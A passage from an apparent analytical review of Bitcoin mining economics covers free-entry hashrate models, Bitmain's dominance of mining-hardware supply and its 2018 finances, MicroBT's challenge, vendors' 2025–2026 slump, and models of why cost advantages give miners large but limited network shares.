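At that point, the miners' combined spending equals the prize, regardless of the puzzle's difficulty. *Targeted Nakamoto* (2024), a proposal for changing Bitcoin's reward rules, derives a similar result for hashrate, which under free entry depends on the reward, the exchange rate and miners' costs.

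Ma and colleagues unrealistically model miners as racing to complete a set number of computations, which favors fast machines more than Bitcoin's lottery does. Their result still holds because, with N identical miners, each wins 1/N of the time under either system.

Difficulty determines how long each block takes. If Bitcoin's developers cut the target block time from ten minutes to five and left the reward per block unchanged, the puzzle would become easier. Ma and colleagues calculate that miners would nevertheless use twice the resources, because they would be competing for twice as many rewards an hour. Making the puzzle easier would therefore not save electricity. Reducing spending would require a smaller reward or a limit on the number of miners.

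The adjustment still dilutes existing miners' income, but only when newcomers enter. Suppose miners together earn $1 million a day and spend $600,000, and a law bans new machines. Difficulty settles where the network produces one block every ten minutes, and the miners keep a profit of $400,000 a day for as long as the ban lasts. If the government lifts the ban, newcomers add machines until total costs reach $1 million a day and the profit disappears. If all the machines are identical, difficulty rises by two thirds.

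Ma and colleagues consider the extreme case of restricted entry, in which a single miner has no possible rivals. Under the same difficulty rule as Bitcoin's, that miner would win every block whatever it spent, so it could run the whole network on a laptop and keep nearly all the reward.

### Identical miners and machines that never stop

Prat and Walter treat miners as identical apart from their size. They acknowledge that electricity prices differ, but argue that only people with cheap power will buy machines, so active miners should have similar costs. If their costs vary, the zero-profit condition applies only to the last machine bought, and a miner with cheaper power can still make a profit.

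The assumption that nobody ever switches a machine off is harder to defend. The network's real hashrate sometimes fell, especially in the first period, and a rule that always takes the larger of two numbers can't reproduce a fall.

The assumption also makes K hard to interpret. The best 28 nm machines of 2014 used 0.7 watts per GH/s, so one TH/s drew 700 watts. At $45 per megawatt-hour, the median price in the University of Cambridge's 2024 survey, the electricity would have cost about $276 a year. Paid forever and discounted at 10% a year, that has a present value of $2,760, which is more than the $1,825 that Prat and Walter estimate for the machine and its electricity together. Buyers must have had very cheap power, discounted the future more heavily, or expected to turn their machines off after a few years. Prat and Walter say their data can't separate the cost of hardware from the cost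 of power, so K is best read only as the total of the two.

More recent data show that assuming machines never stop is reasonable in a boom but poor in a slump. *Hashprice moderates the electricity demand response of Bitcoin miners* (2026) compares miners' power use with wholesale electricity prices. In the range where miners respond, a 1% rise in the power price reduces their consumption by about 0.5% when hashprice is low (25th percentile) and by about 0.3% when it is at its median. When hashprice is high (75th percentile), they barely respond.

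A miner should count the price of a machine when deciding whether to buy it, but not when deciding whether to run it, because by then the money is spent. *Capital Costs Protect the Network* (2026) includes this distinction in a free-entry model by separating hardware costs from operating costs. *A System Dynamics Model of Bitcoin* (2020) omits the hardware price and explains the network's growth by comparing revenue with the cost of energy. That comparison can explain why owners keep machines running, but it overstates how often buying new ones is profitable.

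### The missing twenty months

Prat and Walter left out February 2013 to September 2014, when ASICs replaced graphics cards and FPGAs. Their model requires steady technical progress, and progress in those months was far from steady.

By their estimates, if the cost of one TH/s started at $5.6 million in April 2011 and fell at the first period's rate, it was about $640,000 at the beginning of February 2013. By October 2014 it was $1,825. It had fallen by a factor of about 350 in twenty months, compared with a factor of seven at the earlier rate.

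Income per unit of hashrate, even adjusted for Moore's law, also fell steadily during the transition and then settled at a much lower level, as one would expect under free entry when hardware suddenly becomes far cheaper. But the model can't show who gained during the transition, because in the model everyone can buy the newest machine at the same price. In early 2013, the few companies with working ASICs could decide whether to sell them, to whom, and for how much. The model's close fit before and after the transition is therefore not evidence that private access to better chips was worthless while it lasted.

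### Adding exit and power costs

By 2018 the network had begun to shrink more noticeably during slumps. *Bitcoin Mining and Electricity Consumption* (Dai, Kou and colleagues, 2021) extends the model so that miners can scrap machines as well as buy them. The online supplement to Prat and Walter's published version has a similar extension, but Dai and colleagues object that the miners in it ignore the mix of old and new machines on the network.

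When miners can exit, P has a floor as well as a ceiling. In the simplest case, without technical progress, miners buy machines when P is higher than the running cost plus a yearly charge for the hardware. They scrap machines only when P has fallen some way below the running cost, because a scrapped machine can't earn anything if the price recovers. If hardware cost nothing, the two limits would be equal, miners would always use the latest machines, and the network's revenue would exactly cover its running costs.

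Exit also keeps electricity use in proportion to revenue. Dai and colleagues find that the ratio of the two stays within a limited range when miners can leave. In a model where old machines never stop, power consumption can only rise, so a long fall in revenue could push electricity costs to any multiple of income.

Dai and colleagues compared three models on data from September 2018 to August 2021. The first is Prat and Walter's basic version, which includes only entry. The second adds exit, and the third also adds what they call impetuous entry, a constant inflow of new machines that doesn't depend on profit. They fitted each model to 20 months of data, forecast the next three months, and repeated this five times. The table shows their results converted into typical percentage errors, assuming one observation a day.

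| Forecast period | Entry only | Entry and exit | With impetuous entry added |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to August 2020 | 40% | 17% | 8% |
| August to November 2020 | 43% | 40% | 11% |
| November 2020 to February 2021 | 162% | 162% | 79% |
| February to May 2021 | 155% | 155% | 27% |
| May to August 2021 | 66% | 66% | 66% |

Allowing miners to exit improved the first forecast a great deal and later ones hardly at all. Most of the improvement came from impetuous entry, which Dai and colleagues justify with examples such as power producers who mine with surplus electricity. The fitted inflow was between 54% and 87% of the existing network a year. This steady inflow may partly reflect machines that miners had ordered months earlier for ordinary commercial reasons. Either way, including it improves the forecasts without explaining why miners bought the machines, and it weakens the case that current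 profit alone determined the network's growth after 2018.

The third model also simplifies by assuming that when miners leave, they scrap the same fraction of every type of machine, although in practice they would scrap the oldest first. Its cost estimates are still useful. In the five fitting periods, one TH/s of new hardware cost an estimated $37 to $49 to buy and $27 to $36 a year to run, so buying a machine cost as much as running it for 16 to 18 months. Hardware was a substantial part of the cost of mining, which is another reason not to explain growth by electricity alone.

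Trade records give more direct evidence of purchases than hashrate does. *What Drives Crypto Mining?* (Komaromi, Grinberg and colleagues, 2026) used Chinese and Hong Kong customs data from January 2018 to August 2023 to track shipments of mining machines to other countries. Imports surged mainly in response to cryptocurrency prices and the cost of hardware, as a free-entry model would predict. Cheap electricity and cool weather helped determine which countries bought most. The customs categories include some other computers, and the data don't cover purchases within mainland China.

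Miners do not always respond so promptly. *Smart Timing for Mining* (2025) cites a 2020 study that found miners failed to adjust to price signals after the 2017 bitcoin bubble.

The worst forecasts in the comparison by Dai and colleagues came when miners could not enter or stay freely. From May 2021, China's crackdown cut the country's share of the network from 46% to almost nothing within three months, which none of the three models predicted. A few months earlier, bitcoin's price had soared. Anyone was still free to join the network, but miners wanted more machines than manufacturers could deliver. The hashrate grew far more slowly than the models predicted, and owners of working machines kept unusually high incomes for longer.

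## Bitmain and the concentration of chip supply

Anyone may mine bitcoin, but almost all miners buy their machines from the same few companies. The largest is Bitmain, a Chinese chip vendor that designs the Antminer series and pays a foundry to make the chips. ASICMINER had planned to keep its machines and mine with them, but Bitmain sold most of its own. This made Bitmain very profitable while the price of bitcoin was rising and left it with unsold stock when the price fell.

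### How much of the network Bitmain supplies

The best recent figures come from the University of Cambridge's survey. On 30 June 2024, Bitmain's machines provided 82.0% of the respondents' hashrate, MicroBT's 15.0%, Canaan's 2.1% and all other makers' 0.9%. Forty-six firms answered this question, and the researchers weighted their answers by hashrate.

The firms in the full survey ran 268 EH/s, or 48% of the network. Bitmain's share of the whole network would have been about 39% if miners outside the survey used none of its machines, and about 91% if they used only its machines (both calculated as if all the surveyed firms had answered). The true share is unlikely to be near either limit, but the sample leans towards the United States, which had 75.4% of the respondents' mining activity. The survey collected no hashrate data from China and little from Russia, and miners there may buy from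 different makers.

Earlier estimates of Bitmain's share range from 46% to 75%, partly because they measure different things. Bitmain's September 2018 listing prospectus used sales revenue from machines for all cryptocurrencies, according to Euromoney's *Bitmain listing lifts lid on crypto finances*. Saxo's *Forget ICOs, crypto miners are looking to IPO* compared the computing power that vendors shipped. BitMEX Research, which belongs to a cryptocurrency exchange, estimated the hashrate each vendor sold in a year. CriptoNoticias reports its results, and ForkLog explains the measure. The investment firm CoinShares instead estimated Bitmain's share of the hashrate already running, according to The Block's *Chinese bitcoin miners control 65% of the crypto network's processing power*.

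| Estimate | Period | Bitmain's share | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospectus, via Euromoney | 2017 | 74.5% | Sales revenue, all cryptocurrencies |
| Saxo | 2018 filings | 60% to 65% | Computing power shipped |
| BitMEX Research, via CriptoNoticias | 2017 | 75% | Hashrate sold in the year |
| BitMEX Research, via CriptoNoticias | 2019 | 46% | Hashrate sold in the year |
| CoinShares, via The Block | June 2019 | About 70% | Hashrate running |
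| CoinShares, via The Block | Late 2019 | About 66% | Hashrate running |
| University of Cambridge | June 2024 | 82.0% | Hashrate running at 46 firms |

The 46% and 66% figures for 2019 can both be right, because the first covers newly sold hashrate and the second covers all machines in use. If Bitmain had made 70 of a network's 100 units of hashrate, and miners then bought 20 more, 46% of them from Bitmain, its share of the whole network would fall only to 66%, because the old machines would keep running. The Cambridge figure also counts machines in use, so it is more comparable to CoinShares' 66%. Bitmain probably regained some market share after 2019, but the samples differ too much to show how much.

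### Why supply concentrated

A vendor pays only once to design a chip, however many copies it sells. Suppose a new chip costs $100 million to develop, counting failed attempts, and each machine then costs $557 to make. A vendor that sells a million machines must charge $657 to break even, while one that sells 200,000 must charge $1,057. Miners get no comparable saving from size, since a miner with twice as many machines earns twice as many coins and pays roughly twice the costs.

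An economic model by Arnosti and Weinberg, described in *Proof-of-Work Cryptocurrencies* (Capponi, Ólafsson and Alsabah, 2021), reaches a similar result. Every miner in the model can also make hardware, but one producer ends up supplying all the others, who continue to compete with it as miners. Capponi and colleagues instead treat manufacturing and mining as separate businesses, because industry surveys had found little overlap between them.

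Chip design has also become far more expensive since 2013, when a few hundred thousand dollars paid for a first ASIC. According to BitMEX Research's *Unboxing Bitmain's IPO* (2018), Bitmain tried to release at least three more efficient Bitcoin chips from early 2017, and all of them failed. After the prospectus appeared, BitMEX Research put the cost at almost half a billion dollars in *Unboxing Bitmain's IPO (Part 2)* (2018). It added provisions of $240.4 million in 2017 and $252.7 million in the first half of 2018, which covered both unsold stock and advance payments to suppliers. But in the prospectus, Bitmain attributed the provisions to falling cryptocurrency prices, which had pushed the expected selling price of some machines below their cost, as Floyd reported in *Bitmain By the Numbers* (2018). Half a billion dollars is therefore an upper limit on what the failed designs cost.

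Even a vendor with a good chip has to pay for production before customers receive anything. At the end of 2017, Bitmain had $866 million in advance payments with TSMC, about a third of its revenue that year. Few rivals could have paid that much upfront. According to critics cited by BitMEX Research, TSMC thought Bitmain's investment plans were too optimistic, which may be partly why TSMC wanted so much in advance.

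With that money, Bitmain delivered 3 million machines in the 27 months to March 2018, including 1.9 million of its main Bitcoin model, the Antminer S9. BitMEX Research also reports the argument of Bitmain's defenders that rivals could deliver a few hundred thousand machines a year at best, and that the S9's hashrate was more predictable than that of some more efficient competitors. Predictable output matters to a mining company that works on thin margins and has to budget for power.

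Frequent moves to smaller manufacturing processes add to the expense. The first ASICs used a 130 nm process, and by 2024 the most advanced used 3 nm. Each new process requires a new chip design and another place in the foundry's schedule, and a vendor that misses a move has to sell an older machine at a discount. Bitmain nevertheless kept its lead for more than two years without a better Bitcoin chip than the S9's, so it did not need the newest chip as long as it could deliver a reliable one in bulk.

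Changing foundries also takes time. Re-engineering a TSMC chip so that Samsung can make it usually takes 12 to 18 months, according to *The Next Squeeze in Bitcoin Mining Isn’t Power. It’s Silicon*, a newsletter by the consultant Smid. Bitmain and the newer vendor Bitdeer rely on TSMC, while MicroBT and Canaan rely on Samsung. In November 2025, TweakTown's *Chinese crypto-mining manufacturers order next-gen 2nm GAA chips from Samsung Foundry* relayed a Korean report that MicroBT and Canaan had ordered chips on Samsung's newest process. Mining vendors now compete for production with much larger customers such as Apple and Nvidia, which Smid expects to lengthen waits and slow improvements in efficiency.

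The foundries still serve competing vendors, as they did in 2013, so Bitmain has no exclusive right to an advanced process. Its advantage is that it can place bigger orders and survive more mistakes. The slowdown in chip progress may help newcomers by giving them longer to catch up. TheEnergyMag's *Estimating Bitcoin’s Hashprice and ASIC Market Growth* gives this as a reason several new vendors have entered the market since 2022.

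### Why Bitmain sold machines instead of running them

Bitmain's 2018 prospectus for a Hong Kong share listing showed that little of its income came from mining. Machine sales rose from 77% of revenue in 2016 to 90% in 2017 and 94% in the first half of 2018, according to City AM's *Crypto giant Bitmain reveals all in prospectus for Hong Kong IPO* (2018). Its own mining fell from 18.4% of revenue in 2016 to 3.3% in the first quarter of 2018. Mining income still grew by 250% in 2017, but equipment sales grew by 948%.

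Bitmain would have needed a lot of space and power to run every machine itself. It sold about 1.07 million S9s in 2017, which together would have drawn about 1.6 gigawatts, at 13.5 TH/s per machine and 110 joules per trillion hashes. BreakerMag's *5 Key Takeaways From Bitmain's IPO Application* reports that Bitmain had 11 mining farms in China, with room for nearly 200,000 machines. Because Bitmain sold the machines, thousands of customers had to find the electricity and buildings instead.

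Selling machines also brought in money much sooner than mining with them would have. Bitmain took payment in advance, and during a later shortage, according to Capponi and colleagues, it doubled its prices and sold machines months before it expected to ship them. In 2017 an S9 sold for $1,257 on average and cost about $557 to make, so one sale could pay for the production of two more machines. On Prat and Walter's estimates, a machine would have taken about a year or more to earn that much by mining. While demand lasted, Bitmain could therefore reinvest faster by selling machines than by mining.

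Bitmain's customers also took on the risk that mining income would fall, as KnCMiner's had. Euromoney reported that machines were reselling in 2018 for a tenth of their price the previous December. Each new machine Bitmain sold also reduced the income of earlier buyers. If a vendor has sold 75 of a network's 100 units of hashrate and sells one more, it collects the full price of the new unit, while all the earlier buyers earn slightly less. If it had kept the 75 units and added another, its total income would have risen by only a quarter as much as a newcomer's, because its existing machines would have lost most of what the new one gained. Experienced buyers can allow for future sales by offering less, but they can't know how many machines the vendor will make.

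In a boom, miners compete for machines and the price rises towards what they expect a machine to earn, so a vendor can profit by selling machines for more than they cost to produce. The leaked financial records that BitMEX Research analyzed show this for the S9.

| Period | Average S9 price | Gross margin | Production cost (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $1,429 | 58.8% | $589 |
| 2017 | $1,257 | 55.7% | $557 |
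| January to March 2018 | $1,719 | 69.9% | $517 |
| August 2018 | $499 | −11.6% | $557 (assumed) |

The production cost hardly moved, so most of the change in price came from demand. BitMEX Research took the August price from Bitmain's website and assumed the cost had stayed at its 2017 level, so the actual loss on each machine may have been smaller. A contributor to *Bitmain-sanity?* (Wu, 2018), an annotated reading of the prospectus, remarks that Bitmain priced its machines at market value on "a near real-time basis".

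The link between mining income and machine prices was still evident years later. In late 2024, TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2024) forecast that miners would add 300 EH/s of machines for $18.6 billion over two years, then replace 600 EH/s for $10.8 billion after the market bottomed. That is $62 per TH/s during the expansion and $18 after the slump.

These prices suggest that a vendor should sell a machine when a buyer will pay more than it would earn in the vendor's own data center, after power and other costs, and otherwise run it. Miners who have cheaper electricity than the vendor, or who are more optimistic about bitcoin, can pay that much. In a slump such buyers become scarce, and mining becomes the better use of a machine the vendor has already paid to make.

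Even if Bitmain had kept every machine it made, it could not have become the only miner, as in Ma and colleagues' extreme case, because it had competitors. Miners would have bought from them instead, and those machines would have reduced Bitmain's own mining income.

### The 2018 slump and MicroBT

Selling hardware left Bitmain partly exposed to bitcoin's price. The company had placed large orders in early 2018 because it expected the previous winter's boom to continue. By the end of March it held $1.24 billion of inventory, equal to half its 2017 sales. It had also paid TSMC $666 million in advance and had only $105 million in cash.

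Bitmain also took payment in cryptocurrency and kept much of it. At the end of June its holdings stood at $886.9 million, or 28% of its assets. Caixin Global's *Top Crypto Mining-Equipment Maker Gears Up for IPO* (2018) reports that Bitmain took a $102.7 million charge in the first half because the holdings had lost value. BitMEX Research calculates that in 2017 Bitmain put about 69% of its operating cash flow into Bitcoin Cash, a currency that had split from Bitcoin that year. It warns that this may be an overestimate, because Bitmain would have received some of the coins automatically in the split. Even so, Bitmain had put much of its profit into an asset that was likely to fall when its machine sales fell.

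Bitmain raised $784.7 million from investors between August 2017 and August 2018, nearly all of it in the last three months of that period. BitMEX Research says investors essentially rescued the company as it approached a cash crisis. The most successful company in the industry therefore could not rely on revenue alone, even a few months after its best quarter.

Bitmain's excess inventory is enough to explain its low prices in August 2018, and the company admitted in its prospectus that it had ordered too much. The low prices may also have been an attempt to push weaker rivals out of business, as BitMEX Research suspected.

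If Bitmain did mean to drive out its rivals, it failed with the most important one, MicroBT, which Yang Zuoxing founded after leaving his job as Bitmain's director of design. By August 2018 MicroBT's M10 used 65 joules per trillion hashes, compared with 110 for Bitmain's S9. At $45 per megawatt-hour, replacing an S9 with the same hashrate from M10s would have saved a miner about $240 a year in electricity, nearly half the price of a new S9 at the time.

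MicroBT sold about 600,000 machines in 2019, according to *Bitcoin Mining Unit Manufacturer MicroBT Nibbles at Bitmain's Market Share* (2020). BitMEX Research estimated that Bitmain's share of new hashrate fell to 46% that year. Bitmain regained the technical lead in 2020 with its S19 series. BitMEX tested both companies' machines that August and found the S19 Pro more efficient than MicroBT's M30S+, according to The Block's *Bitmain still has 'slight edge' over rival MicroBT, says BitMEX* (2020), but MicroBT's machines were cheaper and available immediately. By December 2024, MicroBT had a model that matched the efficiency of Bitmain's S21 Pro, at about 15 joules per terahash.

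MicroBT's rise shows that an experienced designer with access to a foundry could overtake Bitmain's technology within a few years, but overtaking its sales proved much harder. MicroBT's machines provided a substantial 15% of the hashrate at the firms in the Cambridge survey, but Bitmain's provided more than five times as much.

### Whether the vendors kept the profit

Bitmain kept much of its revenue as profit during the boom. It reported gross profit of $1.21 billion on revenue of $2.52 billion in 2017, according to CoinDesk's *Bitcoin Mining Giant Bitmain Just Officially Filed for an IPO* (2018). Its gross margin fell from 55% in 2016 to 48% in 2017 and 36% in the first half of 2018 (calculated from the filed figures). Smaller vendors were also profitable in 2017. Saxo put that year's net margins at 46% for Bitmain, 39% for Ebang and 28% for Canaan, although the profit Floyd takes from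 the prospectus implies 38% for Bitmain.

Bitmain's results deteriorated abruptly in 2018. BitMEX Research subtracted leaked first-quarter figures from the filed half-year totals and concluded that Bitmain had made a net loss of $395 million in the second quarter. This estimate is doubtful because the leaked first-quarter net profit is almost identical to the gross profit, which would leave almost nothing for research, salaries or tax. The same subtraction gives a second-quarter gross loss of $107 million, which is more plausible because it fits the margins on individual machines.

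Bitmain still made a profit of $742.7 million over the half-year, according to the Taipei Times (2018). By the end of June, shareholders' equity was $1.62 billion and investors had put in only about $343 million, so most of the equity came from profits. Much of the gain from the boom had therefore stayed in the company, although partly as cryptocurrency and unsold machines. The share offering never took place, and the application expired in March 2019.

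The next shortage, in 2021, again let vendors charge more. According to Smid, prices for the newest machines rose from about $30 per TH/s at launch to between $80 and $100 or more within months, and deliveries took six months or longer. Vendors received the higher price on new orders, and the rest of the gain went to miners who had already ordered at the old price or had machines running.

Mining companies did not keep the benefit of better chips for long. TheEnergyMag found that the S19 Pro did three times as many hashes as the S9 with the same power, but its highest revenue per megawatt-hour, in 2021, was only a third of the S9's 2017 peak. Income per unit of hashrate must therefore have fallen by a factor of nine between the two peaks. The 2020 halving and the much larger network both contributed.

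Vendors captured at most part of what the miners lost, because much of the block reward paid for electricity and foundries also took a share. Fidelity's *How Bitdeer Is Transforming Bitcoin Mining Machines* attributes most of the past decade's efficiency gains to TSMC's manufacturing and only small ones to changes in chip design. This would favor the foundry in negotiations with vendors, but foundries do not report what they earn from mining chips.

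Canaan's shares fell from above $36 in early 2021 to about $0.40 in June 2026, according to *Value Destruction in Bitcoin Microchip Manufacturers* (2026). The share price overstates the damage to the whole business, because Canaan more than quadrupled its number of shares by issuing new ones. The total value of its equity fell by 95%, from roughly $5.5 billion to $280 million. Ebang's shares followed a similar course. Part of the decline reflects the very high expectations of the early 2021 boom, but Canaan also lost $88.7 million in the first quarter of 2026. Its revenue that quarter was $62.7 million, down 68% from the previous quarter.

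Canaan had only 2.1% of the hashrate in the Cambridge survey, so its losses aren't good evidence of how Bitmain or MicroBT did, and those two are private and publish no regular accounts. There is evidence that the leading vendor made large profits in a boom and that smaller vendors had severe losses afterwards. It is unknown whether Bitmain still makes unusually high profits with its 82% share.

### Vendors short of buyers, 2025 to 2026

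The University of Cambridge reported in 2025 that three newcomers, Bitdeer, Auradine and Proto, were winning substantial advance orders and had backing from established mining firms. Their machines were still rare in the 2024 survey. Auradine was among the makers that shared the last 0.9% of the market, and Bitdeer and Proto were not listed by name.

Selling machines then became much harder. By March 2026 hashprice was about $33 a day per PH/s, and many miners were postponing purchases. According to Smid, even Bitmain and MicroBT had excess inventory.

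Auradine, an American company whose investors include the large miner MARA, had produced machines about as efficient as Bitmain's best. In March 2026 it renamed itself Velaura AI and turned to designs for AI chips, which it says can cut a chip's power consumption by up to half. CoinGeek (2026) reports that the company hoped to sell its remaining mining machines and would use any left over to mine until they became obsolete. Smid thinks the fall in demand for mining hardware probably influenced the decision as much as the opportunity in AI did. Canaan had tried a similar route and closed its AI chip business in June 2025.

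Proto belongs to Block, the payments company led by Jack Dorsey. The advance orders that the University of Cambridge mentioned came before the 2026 slump, so they are weak evidence that Proto has gained a lasting share of the market. Support from Block's other businesses may let Proto wait for demand to recover, whereas Auradine depended on venture capital.

Bitdeer, whose founder Jihan Wu also co-founded Bitmain, expanded its own mining instead. Its hashrate rose from 9.0 EH/s in February 2025 to 68 EH/s a year later, and its monthly output rose from 110 bitcoins to 705. CoinGeek attributes this partly to a shortage of customers for its machines. At a hashprice of $32.85 per PH/s per day and an electricity price of $45 per megawatt-hour, a machine that uses 15.5 joules per trillion hashes costs about $17 a day per PH/s to power and leaves about $16. That may be too little to persuade miners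 to buy new machines, but Bitdeer would still earn more by running its unsold machines than by storing them.

Canaan also moved into mining, which became its second source of revenue, although its official policy in 2021 was not to mine for itself. These vendors took up mining when it paid poorly, so their growing hashrate doesn't show that they had found a better way to reinvest. Mining also exposed them to the price risk they had previously passed to customers.

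Bitmain also took on some of that risk by agreeing to supply machines to American Bitcoin, a mining company co-founded by Eric Trump, without expecting payment for two years. In the 2021 shortage, miners had paid Bitmain months before delivery.

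## Why a cheaper miner does not take the whole network

Bitdeer and Canaan can mine with machines they get at production cost, and some other miners have unusually cheap power. Arnosti and Weinberg (2022) show in *Bitcoin: A Natural Oligopoly* that a small cost advantage can give a miner a large share of the network. But in their model, that miner stops expanding well before it owns the whole network, because each new machine reduces the income from the machines it already has.

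### From lower costs to a larger share

Suppose a miner runs a hashrate of x in a network of X. All miners together earn R a day, and each unit of this miner's hashrate costs c a day, including the price of the machine spread over its life. The miner's daily profit is

R·x/X − c·x

Adding a unit of hashrate also raises X, so the miner's income grows by (R/X)(1 − x/X), which is less than the R/X that a unit earns on average. The miner expands until this gain equals c. Solving for its share of the network gives

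x/X = 1 − cX/R

R/X is hashprice. A miner's share therefore equals the percentage by which its cost is below hashprice, and a miner whose cost is above hashprice buys nothing. Hashprice itself depends on the costs of the n miners who take part. Because their shares must add up to 1,

R/X = (sum of their costs)/(n − 1)

Suppose ten miners each pay $50 a day per PH/s and an eleventh pays $40, or 20% less. Their costs add up to $540, and dividing by ten gives a hashprice of $54. The cheaper miner's cost is 25.9% below the hashprice, so it has 25.9% of the network, which is 3.5 times the 7.4% that each rival has.

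The gap in profit is even wider. The cheaper miner has 25.9% of the network and also keeps 25.9% of its income as profit, so its profit is its share squared times the total reward, or 6.7% of the reward. Each rival's profit is about 0.5% of the reward, a ratio of more than 12 to 1.

The cheaper miner's share also depends on how many rivals it has.

| Rivals paying $50 | Hashprice | Cheaper miner's share | Each rival's share |
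|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.00 | 55.6% | 44.4% |
| 3 | $63.33 | 36.8% | 21.1% |
| 10 | $54.00 | 25.9% | 7.4% |
| 100 | $50.40 | 20.6% | 0.8% |

A miner whose cost is 20% below a rival's keeps a share above 20% however many rivals there are, because the rival mines only if its own cost is below hashprice, which puts the cheaper miner's cost more than 20% below hashprice. Arnosti and Weinberg's 2018 version states this as a general rule and adds that a miner takes part only if the percentages by which cheaper miners undercut it add up to less than 100. For example, three competitors with 20% lower costs and five with 10% lower costs would keep a miner out, because the percentages add up to 110. A single competitor could keep it out only if that competitor's costs were zero, so at least two miners always remain.

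The rule applies to total cost. If electricity makes up half of a miner's costs, paying 20% less for power lowers the total by only 10%.

Arnosti and Weinberg applied their formula to 13 October 2020, when miners earned about $11.6 million with 144.3 EH/s, or $80 a day per PH/s. A miner with daily costs of about $76 per PH/s should have had 5.4% of the network, and one with costs of about $72 should have had 10.8%. The second miner's costs are less than 6% lower, but it would own twice as much hardware and earn four times the profit. These are predictions, because individual miners' full costs are not public.

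The result also qualifies the claim that free entry removes miners' profits. In the example with ten rivals, the eleven miners together keep about 12% of the reward. One hundred equal miners would together keep only 1%, which is close to the zero profit that Ma and colleagues derive. Arnosti and Weinberg therefore argue that the website Digiconomist, which assumes miners' costs equal their revenue, probably overestimates Bitcoin's electricity use.

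### Why the cheaper miner stops expanding

Suppose the total reward is $14.58 million a day and the ten rivals run a combined 200 EH/s. The next table shows how the cheaper miner's daily profit changes with its own hashrate.

| Its hashrate | Network | Hashprice | Income | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 EH/s | 220 EH/s | $66.27 | $1.33 million | $0.80 million | $0.53 million |
| 50 EH/s | 250 EH/s | $58.32 | $2.92 million | $2.00 million | $0.92 million |
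| 70 EH/s | 270 EH/s | $54.00 | $3.78 million | $2.80 million | $0.98 million |
| 100 EH/s | 300 EH/s | $48.60 | $4.86 million | $4.00 million | $0.86 million |
| 150 EH/s | 350 EH/s | $41.66 | $6.25 million | $6.00 million | $0.25 million |

The miner's profit peaks at 70 EH/s. Another 1 EH/s would earn about $53,800 a day but reduce the earnings of its existing machines by about $13,900. The net gain of $39,900 would be slightly less than the extra cost of $40,000. A newcomer with the same costs would gain almost $14,000 a day from the same purchase, because it has no existing machines whose earnings would fall.

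At that point the miner has plenty of profit but no good reason to spend it on more hashrate. It would expand again if its costs fell or the reward rose. The size of its lead depends on the cost gap, not on money saved from earlier mining.

This conclusion assumes that each miner takes its rivals' hashrate as given. A miner that could commit to a much larger fleet might earn more. If it ran 291.6 EH/s and all its rivals left, hashprice would be $50, too low for them to return at a profit. The miner would earn $2.9 million a day, about three times as much as before (calculated from the example).

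Getting there would be difficult. Rivals who had already paid for their machines would keep running them as long as hashprice covered the electricity, so the miner might have to accept very low income for years. It would also need four times as much cheap power. With machines that use 15 joules per trillion hashes, 291.6 EH/s would draw about 4.4 gigawatts. Users might also lose confidence in a currency whose ledger one company controlled. Arnosti and Weinberg mention in the 2018 version of their paper that bitcoin's price could fall if mining became more concentrated, although their model leaves this out.

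Dilution also changes how a very large miner responds to weaker competition. Capponi and colleagues show that a miner with more than half of the network reduces its hashrate when its rivals' costs rise. For instance, if two miners have equal costs, each has half of the network. If one miner's costs then triple, the other cuts its hashrate by 25% but its share still rises to 75%, so it wins most of the reward with fewer machines.

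A miner whose advantage is a better chip can also make money by selling the chip. In Arnosti and Weinberg's full model, one maker supplies all the miners and can charge no more than the second-cheapest maker's production cost. Its customers then all pay the same for machines, and their costs differ only in power, cooling, land and labor.

A miner can occasionally earn more by refusing to sell its hardware. In one of Arnosti and Weinberg's examples, the best-placed of three miners earns 44.4% of the reward as profit if it keeps its hardware and 43.8% if it sells. But nobody sells only if every miner with low operating costs can also make hardware cheaply enough to mine at a profit, which they think is unlikely. Bitmain, which sold most of its machines, earned only 9.6% of the world's mining revenue in 2016 and 6.2% in 2017, according to the prospectus figures they cite.

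### When cheap power is limited

Capponi and colleagues argue that mining is less concentrated than Arnosti and Weinberg's model implies, because the most efficient miners cannot get unlimited cheap electricity. Wholesale contracts usually cap how much power a miner can use. To represent this, they subtract a further cost, (γ/2)x², from the miner's profit. It grows faster than hashrate, and a larger γ means tighter capacity. With P for hashprice, the miner's best share becomes

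x/X = (P − c)/(P + γX)

When γ is zero, this is Arnosti and Weinberg's formula. Otherwise the miner stops earlier, which leaves room for competitors with higher costs.

They set the model's values from Bitcoin data for January 2020 to April 2021:

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward | $20 million a day | Average for the period |
| Network | 120 EH/s | Average for the period |
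| Number of miners | 20 | Assumed, from a survey in which 11 large firms had over half of the hashrate |
| Lowest cost | $35.50 a day per PH/s | Electricity for a Bitmain S19 Pro at $50 per megawatt-hour |
| Highest cost | About $167 a day per PH/s | Hashprice |

The other miners' costs are evenly spaced between the two extremes. With these values, the cheapest miner has about 10% of the network. Without the capacity limit but with the same costs, it would have about 42%, and only four of the 20 miners would still take part (both calculated from their formulas). Capponi and colleagues also tried other numbers of miners, including 10 and 50, and found that their results changed little.

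The calibration does not prove that scarce power limited large miners' growth. Capponi and colleagues chose the value of γ that made the model reproduce the network's actual hashrate, rather than measuring it. Their basic cost per unit covers only electricity, so γ also has to account for machines, buildings and staff. For the lowest-cost miner, γ adds about $115 a day to the cost of the last PH/s, more than three times the electricity bill. Some cost beyond that basic bill must have limited large miners, but the calculation can't separate a shortage of cheap power from the ordinary price of hardware.

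Better machines make mining less concentrated in this model, since miners with old hardware have more to gain from an upgrade. Suppose the newest machines would cost $30 a day per PH/s to run, one miner's current fleet costs $40, and another's costs $60. Upgrading also brings adjustment costs from installation, lost mining time and delivery delays. At the lowest adjustment costs that Capponi and colleagues consider reasonable, each miner closes half of its gap to the newest machines. Their running costs fall to $35 and $45, and the leader's advantage shrinks from $20 to $10. Higher adjustment costs preserve more of the lead. If they were twice as high, each miner would close only a quarter of its gap, and the leader would keep an advantage of $15.

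This assumes that smaller miners can get the new machines. In a 2017 Cambridge survey that Capponi and colleagues cite, small miners were much more worried than large ones about finding the capital to keep upgrading. According to the abstract of the published version of their paper (2023), investment spreads mining out unless larger miners have a significant advantage in acquiring new hardware. ASICMINER briefly had such an advantage in 2013.

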